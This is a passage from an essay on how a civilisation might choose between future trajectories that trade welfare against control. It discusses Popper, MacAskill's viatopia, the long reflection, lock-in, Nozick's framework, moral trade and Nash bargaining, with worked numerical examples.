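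A drawback of the rule is that past choices limit present ones. If two societies in B have the same values and the same options, the rule may let one move to A but forbid the other from doing so because it once had A+. The rule can also leave a society with no permitted choice when people fail to foresee their options. Suppose a society gives up A+ for B, B proves unworkable, and only A and D remain. If the acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.8, both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both. The society should obviously take A, which is better than D at all of those weights, and treat the loss as bad luck.

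Petersen argues that a society that follows such a rule, even for a long time, does not end up with a complete ranking if people foresee the possible choices, because the set of plans they could permissibly have followed never shrinks. When unforeseen options appear, the set can narrow somewhat, but the number of mutually unranked options permanently limits how far. Petersen's example is a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay.

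A critic in the online discussion of Petersen's article objects that the narrowing still happens, but at the beginning, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that the same agent, offered the same options again, might pick differently. This is a fair reply about a single agent's preferences, but it would be less comforting to people born centuries after a society chose its plan, who would live with the result without ever having had the wider choice.

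### When successive generations choose

Thornley's rule is natural for one person who remembers what they gave up. But suppose the first generation moves from A+ to B and a much later one moves from B to A. Neither ends up with a future worse than one it could have kept, because the later generation never had A+. An argument about the rationality of a single agent therefore gives the later generation no reason to stay in B unless we treat the whole civilisation as one agent. Most people don't regard their ancestors' decisions as their own.

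The loss is still real, because people will live in A when others like them could have lived in A+. The rule might prevent this, but only if later generations know that their ancestors rejected A+. Societies usually keep better records of what they did than of what they decided against. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on this knowledge, the chance that it survives falls below one half after fourteen generations and is about 0.6 per cent after a hundred.

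Descendants may know from the records exactly what their ancestors gave up and still see no reason to let it limit their own choices. A society that values continuity with its past has such a reason. Gustafsson would call this attachment irrational, but many people care about carrying on what earlier generations began, and it isn't clear why this should matter less than other things they value. They can include continuity among the standards by which they judge futures, but they cannot ensure that their descendants will do the same.

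The founders could instead make it impossible to return from B to A, for instance by adopting a constitution that nobody can amend. Gustafsson points out that removing one's own later options is a separate choice with its own disadvantages, and that people may not have that choice. If the founders do have it, most of the burden falls on others. To prevent the loss of one point of welfare, the founders would take away every later generation's power to leave B, even if it became clear that A was better.

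The founders can also anticipate what their successors will do. Let *r* be the chance that a later generation moves from B to A, and suppose this happens so soon that only the final state matters. Leaving A+ then has an expected score of 2 + 8*r* for welfare and 10 − 8*r* for control. It is better than staying when the weight on welfare is below

8(1 − *r*) / (17 − 16*r*)

This threshold is about 0.47 if the successors are sure to stay in B, 0.44 if the chance that they leave (*r*) is 50 per cent, and 0.31 if it is 90 per cent. With acceptable weights from 0.3 to 0.8, leaving A+ remains admissible unless *r* is above about 0.91. Gustafsson's precaution would rule out the move however small the risk, which seems far too strict for founders who can estimate that risk.

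The founders can reduce the size of the loss as well as its probability. Returning from B involves a loss because something that made A+ better has disappeared in the meantime, such as a skill, an institution or an undamaged landscape. If the founders preserve these things, a later generation that wants to turn back may be able to reach A+ itself. That generation would not need to remember what its ancestors gave up or feel bound by what they chose.

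## Pursuing an ideal, solving problems one by one, or postponing the choice

Founders who preserve what a later generation would need to reverse their choice leave part of the decision to that generation. They could leave more of it by not yet committing to A (10 for welfare, 2 for control) or B (2 for welfare, 10 for control). Some people would choose an ideal anyway and build towards it, while others would set ideals aside and deal with the most urgent problems. A more recent proposal is to aim for a condition from which people can still reach many good futures.

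### Popper's case against planning an end state

The philosopher Karl Popper described utopian planning as starting from a picture of the ideal society and treating every policy as a means of reaching it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed "piecemeal engineering" instead. Reformers look for the worst evils in their society, such as hunger or unemployment, and try to remove them one at a time. They design single institutions, such as a health insurance system, and can repair or abolish the ones that fail.

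Popper's main argument, which he put most directly in the essay *Utopia and Violence* (1948), goes roughly like this:

1. Utopian planners cannot tell whether a step is rational until they have settled on an ultimate aim.
2. Reason and evidence can show which means would achieve an aim, but they cannot establish which ultimate aim is correct.
3. Planners with different ultimate aims therefore cannot settle their disagreement by argument.
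4. Rebuilding a whole society takes a long time, and the plan will fail if people start to pursue other aims.
5. The planners will therefore have to suppress rival aims, by propaganda and in the end by violence.

He thought that people agree much more easily about evils, because they can see that hunger is bad without a theory of the perfect society. Reformers also learn more from small changes. If a government changes everything at once and the results are bad, nobody can tell which change was responsible. And if a plan takes generations, people may make sacrifices for an ideal their successors no longer want.

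The second step is the most disputable, and anyone who expects moral reflection to identify the best future will reject it. The fifth doesn't follow automatically either, since people who disagree about ultimate aims can sometimes vote, compromise or live apart. Reformers who follow Popper's advice in the hope of avoiding the choice between A and B may still face it once they have removed the evils that everyone recognises. They would have to decide whether the lack of control in A is an evil to remove or is acceptable in return for living extremely well, which depends on the weight they give to control.

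### Viatopia and its primary goods

William MacAskill shares Popper's distrust of utopias. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he points out that people since Plato have described ideal societies that their descendants found dystopian, and he expects our own ideals would look no better to our descendants. This record is evidence of error only if the descendants were better judges, rather than just people with different values. Either way, a planner whose successors will probably abandon the plan has reason for caution.

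MacAskill thinks piecemeal reform is not enough when many huge problems arrive together. He expects this to happen during the development of superintelligence, artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Governments might have to decide whether to speed up that development to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. The rule of solving the most urgent problem first gives them no way to judge which of these goals matters more, and it may favour quick gains over the long-run future.

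His alternative is viatopia, a halfway condition from which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Travellers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they can still see the point of climbing to higher ground. The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought suggests that there are also *societal* primary goods, which would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for:

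- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent war and other competition that destroys more than anyone gains
- the ability to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, and people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and decision procedures should help people achieve what they value. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He offers both lists as illustrations, not as a definition.

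The goods are less neutral than the comparison with Rawls implies. Someone who wants a universe without life, because it would contain no suffering, would not value a very low risk of extinction. Two of the conditions are also in tension, since arrangements that nobody can easily overturn rule out the futures in which people would have overturned them. A viatopia would therefore favour some futures over others, though perhaps far less than a utopia would.

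The definition becomes harder to apply if A and B have no ranking. A society could then be on track for either one and still have no correct answer to find when it has to choose. At most, a viatopia could put the society in a good position to choose, but the choice itself would be as hard as it is now.

### What piecemeal reformers would do anyway

Piecemeal reformers would seek most of the same goods. Poverty, war and the danger of catastrophe are evils that people can recognise today, and knowledge and trade help to reduce them. Popper also had his own reason to keep options open, because he valued democracy mainly as a way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. If the two approaches always lead to the same actions, viatopia is a new name for piecemeal reform.

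Solving problems one by one and aiming for viatopia lead to different choices when keeping options open means giving up a benefit now and closing them would hurt nobody yet. Suppose a government could sell permanent rights to the resources of other planets and spend the money on hospitals. Patients are suffering now and the sale would harm nobody yet, so a piecemeal reformer has a good reason to sell. Someone aiming for viatopia would want to refuse, or to offer a lease that expires. Such cases may be rare, but they include some of the decisions that matter most to the very long-run future.

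A different objection is that local improvement may do as well as pursuing a narrow target. Suppose reformers start in D (4, 4) and accept only changes that raise welfare or control without lowering the other. They reach C (5, 5) and stop, because moving towards A or B would mean giving up some welfare or control. Suppose also that there is an equal chance that only welfare matters, in which case A is right, or that only control matters, in which case B is right. Picking A or B then gives a future worth 10 or 2, an average of 6. C is worth 5 in both cases, so the reformers have missed a slightly better gamble.

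This assumes that the utopian planners get where they are going. If they succeed with probability *q* and otherwise end up in D, their expected score is

6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 2*q*

which beats C only if *q* is above one half. If failure destroys civilisation, and so scores zero, *q* has to be above 5/6. Few attempts to build an ideal society have had odds like that. The harder the target is to hit, the better local improvement looks, so the claim that near-best futures are rare and hard to reach actually strengthens the case against aiming straight at one.

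MacAskill can agree, since he doesn't recommend aiming straight at one. He claims that people can first improve their chances of hitting the target, whereas reformers who stop at C never will. To support this, he would need to show that pursuing viatopia raises those chances more than ordinary reform does. So far he has an argument from analogy and a provisional list. The dispute also depends on how demanding the correct standard is. If C already has most of the value that people could achieve, stopping there loses little.

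### The long reflection

One proposal for what a viatopia would look like is the long reflection, a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what to aim for before committing itself. The idea predates the word "viatopia". Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its potential stays low. It then reflects on what it wants, and only afterwards sets out to achieve it.

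People could keep doing other things in the meantime, but Ord requires them to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking any bold step that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology. He guesses that the bare minimum of binding international rules would work better than a single world state. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the whole process would take, which range from centuries to millions of years.

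### What waiting is worth

The main argument for waiting is that people may learn something. Economists use "option value" for what is gained by keeping a choice open until more is known. In the example, choosing now yields 6 on average. Suppose that by waiting people have a chance *p* of learning which future is right, and that if they don't learn it they choose as they would have done today. If *c* is the cost of the delay, waiting yields

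10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) − *c* = 6 + 4*p* − *c*

Waiting is worthwhile if its option value, 4*p*, is more than *c*. With a one-in-four chance of learning the answer, the option value is 1 point.

If A and B have no ranking, there is no answer to learn, so *p* is zero and this reason for waiting disappears. Someone unsure whether a ranking exists can still give waiting some value. If they think there is a 50% chance that one exists, and a 50% chance that people would find it if it does, *p* is 0.25 again. But someone convinced that A and B are on a par cannot justify a thousand-year delay by saying that we might find out which is better.

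That person may have other reasons to wait. Research might make possible a new future that scores 10 for both welfare and control, which would be better than A and B at every weighting that gives both standards some weight. People might also learn that A would not actually score 10 for welfare. These are discoveries about what is possible, so they don't depend on there being a correct weight.

Reflection could also produce a confident answer that is wrong. If people act on a conclusion that is right with probability *r*, the expected score is 10*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + 8*r*. That gives 8 when *r* is 0.75, but only 6 when *r* is 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin today. Ten thousand years of debate would therefore not improve the expected score if they left everyone certain but no more likely to be right.

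### Whether time alone would help

The size of *p* depends on what stops people from knowing the answer now. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai argues that human flaws are a bigger obstacle than a shortage of time. He says people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, they are easy to manipulate, and much of their moral behaviour is a competition for status. Fixing these flaws would take what Dai calls a "Long Self-Correction", which might fail. His main reason for hope is that humans seem to have improved over a very long period, though nobody quite understands how.

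In the discussion that follows, Ord says he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He expects the long reflection to continue the messy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and he is wary of making it more formal in case people get stuck. But he and Dai still seem to differ about the order of events. Ord's book puts existential security before the reflection, while Dai thinks humanity cannot be secure until the correction is largely finished, because people with these flaws may go wrong during the process or end it too early out of overconfidence.

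Others doubt that people can do this kind of thinking in isolation. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, observes that Thucydides meant to write history for all time but could only have written it during a particular war. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that relied on it, and philosophers who owe their leisure to the long reflection might be just as uncritical of whatever sustains it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that competition rewards people for using information well. Japan shut out most of the world for over two centuries, and the essay finds no great advance that resulted. However, this example shows little about ethics, because competition rewards what works, whether or not it is right.

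Lack of experience may be the more serious gap. A contributor to the discussion of Dai's proposal imagines a high-school student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. A civilisation could make the same mistake about A or B if it only thought about them. The contributor recommends moving forward a little, seeing what happens and deliberating again, which is close to what Popper recommended. Reflection that included small trials of different ways of living would probably have a higher *p* than debate alone.

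### Losses and dangers during the wait

Even a long delay takes up little of the whole future. Suppose civilisation will last a billion years, people live in C while they reflect for 10,000 years, and the scores add up from century to century. The waiting generations get 5 instead of an average of 6. Waiting is still better if *p* is more than about one in 400,000. MacAskill made this sort of comparison when he said that 10,000 years is nothing to a species that may be around for billions.

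But the people who live through those years make all the sacrifices. Stocker asks why 500 generations should give up their own interests for descendants who are further from them than they are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat the living as pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. The strength of this objection depends on what people must forgo during the reflection. Most might hardly notice the loss of a few irreversible projects, but they would have a real grievance if they had to forgo longer lives, which Stocker thinks would have to be considered before they were allowed.

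The risk of losing the ability to choose matters much more than the lost time. Let *s* be the probability that people can still choose after waiting, and suppose that choosing now would avoid that risk. The table gives the value that *s* must exceed for waiting to be better, assuming waiting has no other drawbacks.

| What happens if people lose the choice | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
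| Someone imposes D, which scores 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Civilisation ends, which scores 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Small risks build up over such a long period. Ord estimates that humanity faced about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction in the twentieth century. At that rate, it would have roughly a 37 per cent chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years. His estimate for the twenty-first century is 1 in 6, and at that rate the chance would be about one in 80 million. This explains why he wants security first, since a civilisation that has not secured its survival is unlikely to survive a long reflection.

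Stocker objects that people cannot get that far without making the decisions they were supposed to postpone. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power, and either would shape everything that followed. Some supporters also expect people to enhance their own intelligence before they reflect, although whether to do so is one of the most important questions they would have to consider. He is probably right that no group could start with every option open. But the objection is weaker if some decisions close off fewer options than others. A treaty that limits weapons leaves later generations with more choices than a redesigned human genome does, so people could still prefer the route to safety that closes off the fewest options.

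Competition is another danger. Whoever settles the galaxy first may gain so much that they are better off breaking the agreement to wait. Stocker adds that each group's fear of the others makes waiting less attractive, and he concludes that nobody would complete the reflection if everyone knew that breaking the agreement was in their own interest. Whether breaking it is in a group's interest depends on the stakes. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 10, moving first at 8 and being beaten by a rival at 2. The group does better to wait if it is at least 75 per cent sure that nobody else will move. With ten groups, each would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each of the other nine. That much trust would be hard to maintain for centuries, but not impossible, and inspections could help. If moving first were worth more than 10, though, even complete trust would not be enough, and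 only force would make the groups wait.

### A waiting period is also a trajectory

The economist Robin Hanson thinks force on this scale would be the real result. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that many small choices move in the same direction and add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more government control than preventing a nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world of debate and might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

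If each of 200 governments could veto an end to the reflection, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to end it, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 13 per cent.

Hanson's argument about ordinary change is less convincing. He counts a change as irreversible if undoing it would cost too much, and in this sense nobody can bring back the world of 1900. But option value requires only that people can still reach both A and B from where they are, which may remain true even if society changes beyond recognition. A government could protect those two possibilities without freezing everything else. It would still have to know which changes threatened them, and Hanson could fairly reply that nobody can predict this centuries ahead.

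Some readers of Hanson's essay answered that the alternatives could be worse. In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one of them accepts that the reflection might last for ever but still prefers it to extinction, or to economic pressure that gradually strips away what people now value. The same reader notes that most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries, so people may tolerate a slow-changing world better than Hanson expects. Much of the dispute is about values. Hanson replies that he would rather have the possible future economy he has described, run by emulated human minds and without any constraints, than an eternal reflection. Another participant argues that if such technologies arrive within a century or two, a reflection that takes many centuries will reach its conclusions too late to affect them.

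A waiting period is therefore one of the trajectories people have to compare. It has its own scores for welfare and control, its own winners and losers, and some chance of becoming permanent. If life in it were much like life in C and it never ended, its value would be 5, less than the 6 people could expect from choosing blindly between A and B. If the chance that it never ends is *e*, the expected value of waiting is 5*e* + (1 − *e*)(6 + 4*p*). When *p* is 0.25, this falls below 6 if *e* is more than one half. A modest risk of permanence is tolerable if life during the waiting period is decent, but much less so if the period resembles the authoritarian order that Stocker and Hanson fear.

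### How long reflection has to last

Many of these dangers would shrink if the reflection were short. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that MacAskill spoke in 2018 of 10,000 or even a million years, but that by 2026 people in the field were taking seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough. The change rests on the assumption that artificial intelligence will speed up reflection as much as it speeds up research.

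Torges thinks this conflates two things, "learning" and "becoming". Learning means gaining more accurate beliefs, and advanced AI could accelerate it enormously. People willing to defer to such systems could act on the results at once, although understanding them would take longer. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges argues that on most plausible views this is at least partly a matter of choice, and that no procedure for making that choice is privileged, so there may be no fact for an AI system to report.

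In his examples, a person asks what a wiser version of himself would want. Suppose an AI system runs countless simulations and tells him that after more reflection he would devote himself to maximising some crystalline structure. Learning this alone wouldn't make him value such structures. Only the experiences his simulated self went through could do that, and he hasn't had them. He could let the system decide for him, but he would first have to choose whether it should follow his present values or the ones he would come to hold.

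According to Torges, a prediction of the chooser's eventual choice would not help him decide either. He hears the prediction before he chooses, so it can be accurate only if he still makes the predicted choice after hearing it. In that case, the prediction either describes the choice he would have made anyway or causes the choice it predicts.

This seems right about caring, but people don't have to share a judgement to act on it. A patient may take a doctor's advice without going to medical school, and someone who trusts their own future judgement could similarly follow it early. Torges's best answer is that the patient already wants to be healthy, while the person in his example doesn't yet want what the advice would bring. He thinks such changes in what a person wants require experience and practice, which take about as long as a human life. Reflection would then take decades, much longer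 than a few weeks and much shorter than 10,000 years, at least for anyone who insists on going through it personally.

Becoming also complicates the calculation of option value. Suppose a person starts by giving welfare and control equal weight, so that A and B both score 6. After long reflection she cares only about control, and B scores 10. She has gained 4 points by waiting if we use her new standard, but nothing if we use her old one, by which B is still worth 6. We should use the new standard if her values changed because she discovered a truth, but nothing requires us to prefer it if she simply made herself into a different person. She may still be glad to have chosen for reasons that are fully her own, but that is a different benefit from having found the right answer.

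### Short pauses and gradual lock-in

People don't need to decide in advance how long to wait if they can extend the wait as they go. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI might pause frontier development for a month, perhaps alone and without losing its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. A global convention could also write a constitution that lasted only a year and then had to be renegotiated. The process might take months, or thousands of years if the people in charge wanted to do all the reflecting themselves.

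He arrived at this idea by considering a danger that works the same way. Suppose the leaders of a world government are secure for ten years and use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty. They use those twenty years to secure forty more, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It is a form of persistent path-dependence, in which early events shape outcomes for a very long time. The point of no return can come long before anyone has the means to hold power permanently, even if nobody planned it.

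How long such a regime lasts depends on whether it becomes more secure with each period. If the first period is 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the last, ten periods take 10,230 years. If the regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten, and it will certainly fall eventually. But if its chance of failure is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later period, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

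Rulers who extend their own power benefit from each extension, while a country that extends a pause has to accept the drawbacks again each time. If it has a 90 per cent chance of renewing a one-month pause each month, the pause will last ten months on average. A pause that lapses unless people renew it will tend to end too early, whereas a reflection that continues until everyone agrees to stop may never end. Letting the pause lapse by default seems safer where people distrust whoever is in charge, since leaders who can keep renewing a pause also have time to entrench themselves.

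### Keeping many futures open

Waiting preserves a choice only if the options survive in the meantime. The architect Indy Johar focuses on this problem in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He uses "optionality" to mean the room a civilisation has to respond to events, including ones nobody can foresee. Shocks to food, water and energy reduce it because they harm the poor most, weaken trust in institutions and push governments towards conflict. A society that postponed its major decisions but let its soil and water supplies deteriorate would later have fewer futures to choose from.

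Johar contrasts optionality with continuity, which he takes to be the aim of longtermism. A civilisation could survive with its institutions, technologies, elites and archives intact and still lose most of the ways humanity might have developed. The contrast is useful because survival and variety are easy to confuse. It is less fair to longtermists, since Ord and MacAskill both want to keep a wide range of futures possible and proposed the long reflection partly for that purpose.

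Johar goes further and claims that losing optionality has an effectively infinite downside, because nobody can count the futures it closes off. But being unable to count the losses doesn't make them infinite. If it did, almost every major decision would have an infinite downside, since each one closes off futures that nobody can list, and the claim wouldn't help anyone choose between decisions. People also have good reason to prevent many of those futures. For example, a constitution is better if it reliably rules out slavery, even though this reduces the number of possible futures.

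In the example, keeping both A and B within reach is worth up to 4 points, but also keeping D available adds nothing, because C is better than D by both standards. Keeping a future open is worth a sacrifice only if people might later have good reason to choose it. Johar's test, whether a policy leaves a society able to act under stress, is more practical and easier to defend. Repairing soil or securing a river system that supplies billions of people would help in A, B and C, so supporters of all three can fund it before they agree on anything else.

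## Dividing the future among several ideals

The supporters of A (10 for welfare, 2 for control) and B (2 for welfare, 10 for control) will eventually run out of projects that both want to fund. Even then, they may not have to choose between A and B, because a civilisation with many regions or planets could follow one ideal in some places and the other elsewhere. People who cannot agree on what the future should be like may find it easier to agree on how much of it each group gets.

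### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed such a division in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Henry Ford, and asks whether any one society would be best for all of them. He thinks not, either because different lives are best for different people or because many very different lives tie as best. He proposes a "framework" in which people can found any kind of community, join any that will admit them, and leave if they wish. A community may be much stricter than the framework, so a small communist community, for example, may refuse to let members opt out of equal sharing.

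The appeal of dividing the future depends on what people want for others. If they care only about their own lives, those who value welfare can live in communities like A, those who value control can live in communities like B, and everyone scores 10 by their own standard. But someone who wants all of humanity to enjoy A's level of welfare will object that people in B have a welfare score of only 2. Nozick calls utopians "imperialistic" if they would force their ideal on everyone, and accepts that his framework cannot satisfy them. It suits "missionary" utopians, who want to persuade everyone, and "existential" ones, who only want their kind of community to exist somewhere.

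The framework also ranks B above A, because a guaranteed right to leave would give the people in A more control than they have. A community could copy A's comforts, but it could not copy A exactly if those comforts depend on keeping people where they are.

Nozick admits that leaving is harder in practice than in theory. Moving costs money, and so does finding out what other communities are like. There may be too few like-minded people to found the community someone wants, and some communities may hide the alternatives from their members. Telling people to leave a community where they have spent most of their lives is also much harsher than telling them not to join it. He proposes that members sign a contract that entitles them to compensation if the community changes in specified ways, and they could use the money to move. Such a contract helps only people who could negotiate before they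 joined.

Children do not choose the community they grow up in, which is a problem for Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, where people are free to form, join and leave communities. *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a blog essay, points out that the framework would allow highly illiberal communities and that the state would have to protect people's right to leave them. This right is not much use to an eighteen-year-old who cannot read and has never heard of another way of life. Nozick thought that someone must make sure children know about the alternatives, but a community may depend on their not knowing. A state that checked what every community taught would be doing far more than the "minimal state" he defended, which only enforces contracts and protects people from force, theft and fraud. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses a criticism by the political theorist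 Chandran Kukathas, who denies Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. The problem of children seems a good reason to agree with Kukathas.

Communities also share things that they cannot easily divide. Nozick thinks that people who own land together may make rules for it, but he could not decide what a majority may ban on public streets. The same problem arises on a larger scale with rivers and the atmosphere, because people cannot escape a neighbouring community's pollution by declining to join it. Putting communities on different planets or in different galaxies would prevent many of these conflicts, but it would also make communities harder to leave. For example, the nearest large galaxy to ours is about 2.5 million light years away.

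### Moral trade

Communities in Nozick's framework can mostly leave one another alone, but people with different ideals can often do better by making deals. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice. This is a moral trade, an exchange that people with different moral views all think makes the world better.

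Even direct opponents can trade. If one person is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, their donations will largely cancel out. They could give the money to Oxfam instead, if both think $2,000 for Oxfam is better than $1,000 for each campaign.

Trust is difficult because Victoria has to know both that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord suggests that the parties could deposit money that they lose if they break the deal, but no contract can establish what someone would have done without the deal. This gets harder to judge over time, which is a serious problem for a deal between civilisations meant to last for centuries. People might also start doing things that others hate in order to be paid to stop.

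Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to whole galaxies. In its example, most people have common-sense moral views and would be happy with a utopia in the Milky Way. A small minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach, which the majority hardly cares about. The minority would then give up only a tiny fraction of what it wants.

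Trade works here because one of the views is easily satisfied. It can also work when people value different places, or when some want resources soon and others are willing to wait. The same resources can sometimes serve two ideals at once. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Dividing the future works badly when each side wants all the resources for a use that the other considers worthless. Forethought imagines two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. Each would probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other worshipper, although the two worshippers' views look more alike. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds that even a perfect compromise between two such parties has limited benefits. If each owns one galaxy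 and they find a use for both that is almost ideal by both views, each has only doubled what it would have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred parties to find a use that is nearly ideal by all their views.

### Nash's solution

Many deals may be better for both sides than no deal, and the two sides will usually prefer different ones. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. A side's gain is its score under the deal minus its fallback, which is the score it would get without an agreement.

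Let one party judge the future only by welfare and the other only by control, and suppose that each gets 2 if they fail to agree. If value is proportional to resources and a share *s* of the resources goes to A, with the rest going to B, welfare is 2 + 8*s* and control is 10 − 8*s*. The product of the gains is

8*s*(8 − 8*s*) = 64*s*(1 − *s*)

which is largest when *s* is one half.

| Deal | Welfare | Control | Product of gains |
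|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 10 | 2 | 8 × 0 = 0 |
| Everything to B | 2 | 10 | 0 × 8 = 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Half to A, half to B | 6 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The even split beats C. A compromise with equal scores would have to give each party more than 6 to beat the split.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. First, no other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other. Second, parties in identical positions get the same. Third, removing deals that nobody would have chosen does not change the result, so the solution avoids a fault of minimax regret. Fourth, the result does not depend on the units in which each party measures its score, which is useful here because welfare and control have no common unit. If we doubled every control score, the products would be 32 for the split and 18 for C, and the split would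 still win.

Because the solution ignores units, it also ignores how much is at stake for each side. If one party faced agony and the other only inconvenience, multiplying the gains would not reveal that difference, which a utilitarian would want to know before dividing anything.

The fallback can change the result completely. When the parties divide resources between A and B, their scores always add up to 12. Nash's solution gives each party its fallback score plus half of what remains of the 12 after both fallback scores are subtracted.

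| Fallback for welfare | Fallback for control | Share of resources for A | Final welfare | Final control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 3/4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 4 | 8 |

A party that could do well without an agreement, perhaps because it already holds most of the territory, gets a larger share. The larger share gives it a reason to sign but isn't evidence that its ideal is better.

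The split also depends on the assumption that half the resources produce half the value. If half could produce 70 per cent of the value, each party would get 8.4. If advanced societies need so many people that half the resources would produce only a quarter, each would get 3, and C would be clearly better than the split. Forethought also expects bargaining now to have different results from bargaining later, because people who are still fairly poor may settle for goods that soon satisfy them, whereas people who are already very rich may want ever more galaxies.

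Unlike a coin toss between A and B, an even split guarantees each ideal a share of the future. But its scores of 6 are also averages, so people who want everyone to have a decent minimum of both welfare and control may still prefer C.

### Parliaments, majorities and markets

A single decision-maker who is unsure which standard is correct can imagine a similar negotiation. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the welfare theory has a probability of 0.6 and the control theory 0.4, the welfare delegates could win every vote and give everything to A. To prevent this, Bostrom proposed that the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. This gives the control delegates something to bargain with, and a 60-40 division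 of resources is a natural result.

The parliament needs a fallback in case its members make no deal, though, and it is not obvious what that should be. Victoria and Paul both know what will happen without a deal, but as Ord observes, a person torn between moral theories has no such known outcome. Whoever designs the parliament has to invent one, and the figures above show how much can depend on it.

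Real majorities don't have to negotiate, and Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't value much but a minority values highly. In the galaxy example, most voters might forbid settlements outside the Milky Way because they found them slightly distasteful, and the minority would lose almost everything it cared about. This can happen because a vote measures how many people object but not how strongly they object. Vote trading can partly correct this, as when a small party supports several government bills in return for the one policy it cares about most.

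Markets do reflect how strongly people want things, at least when they can pay. A standard theorem in economics shows that a competitive market reaches an undominated outcome if, among other conditions, people can trade everything they value and nobody's use of resources affects others outside the market. An outcome is undominated if no available alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Which undominated outcome the market reaches depends on what people owned at the start.

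Suppose that 60 per cent of people favour A, 40 per cent favour B, and each puts their own resources towards their ideal.

| Procedure | Share of resources for A | Welfare | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| Moral parliament with proportional bargaining | 60% | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Market, equal wealth | 60% | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Market, B's supporters own nine-tenths of the wealth | 10% | 2.8 | 9.2 |
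| Nash's solution, two equal parties with fallbacks of 2 | 50% | 6 | 6 |

All five results are undominated, so requiring an undominated outcome does not help people choose among the procedures. The procedures differ in whether they give weight to numbers, probabilities, wealth or bargaining position, and people need a view about fairness to decide which of these should count.

The theorem may also not apply to ideals. Someone who wants everyone to control their own life cares about what happens on other people's land, but few markets let them pay for it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) asks whether the usual case for liberal institutions will hold in the far future. Markets gather information and encourage innovation, but a few owners may come to dominate them, and deals can harm outsiders. Democracy can correct mistakes and encourage spending on shared goods, but these benefits may also depend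 on conditions that do not last. It seems unwise to make any one procedure permanent just because it works well today.

### Threats and early deals

A party can improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose each party's fallback is 2, and the welfare party credibly threatens to do damage if the talks fail. If the damage would lower the welfare party's fallback to 1 and the control party's to 0, Nash's solution now gives 6.5 to welfare and 5.5 to control, even though nobody has carried out the threat. Both sides then have a reason to develop ways of harming each other.

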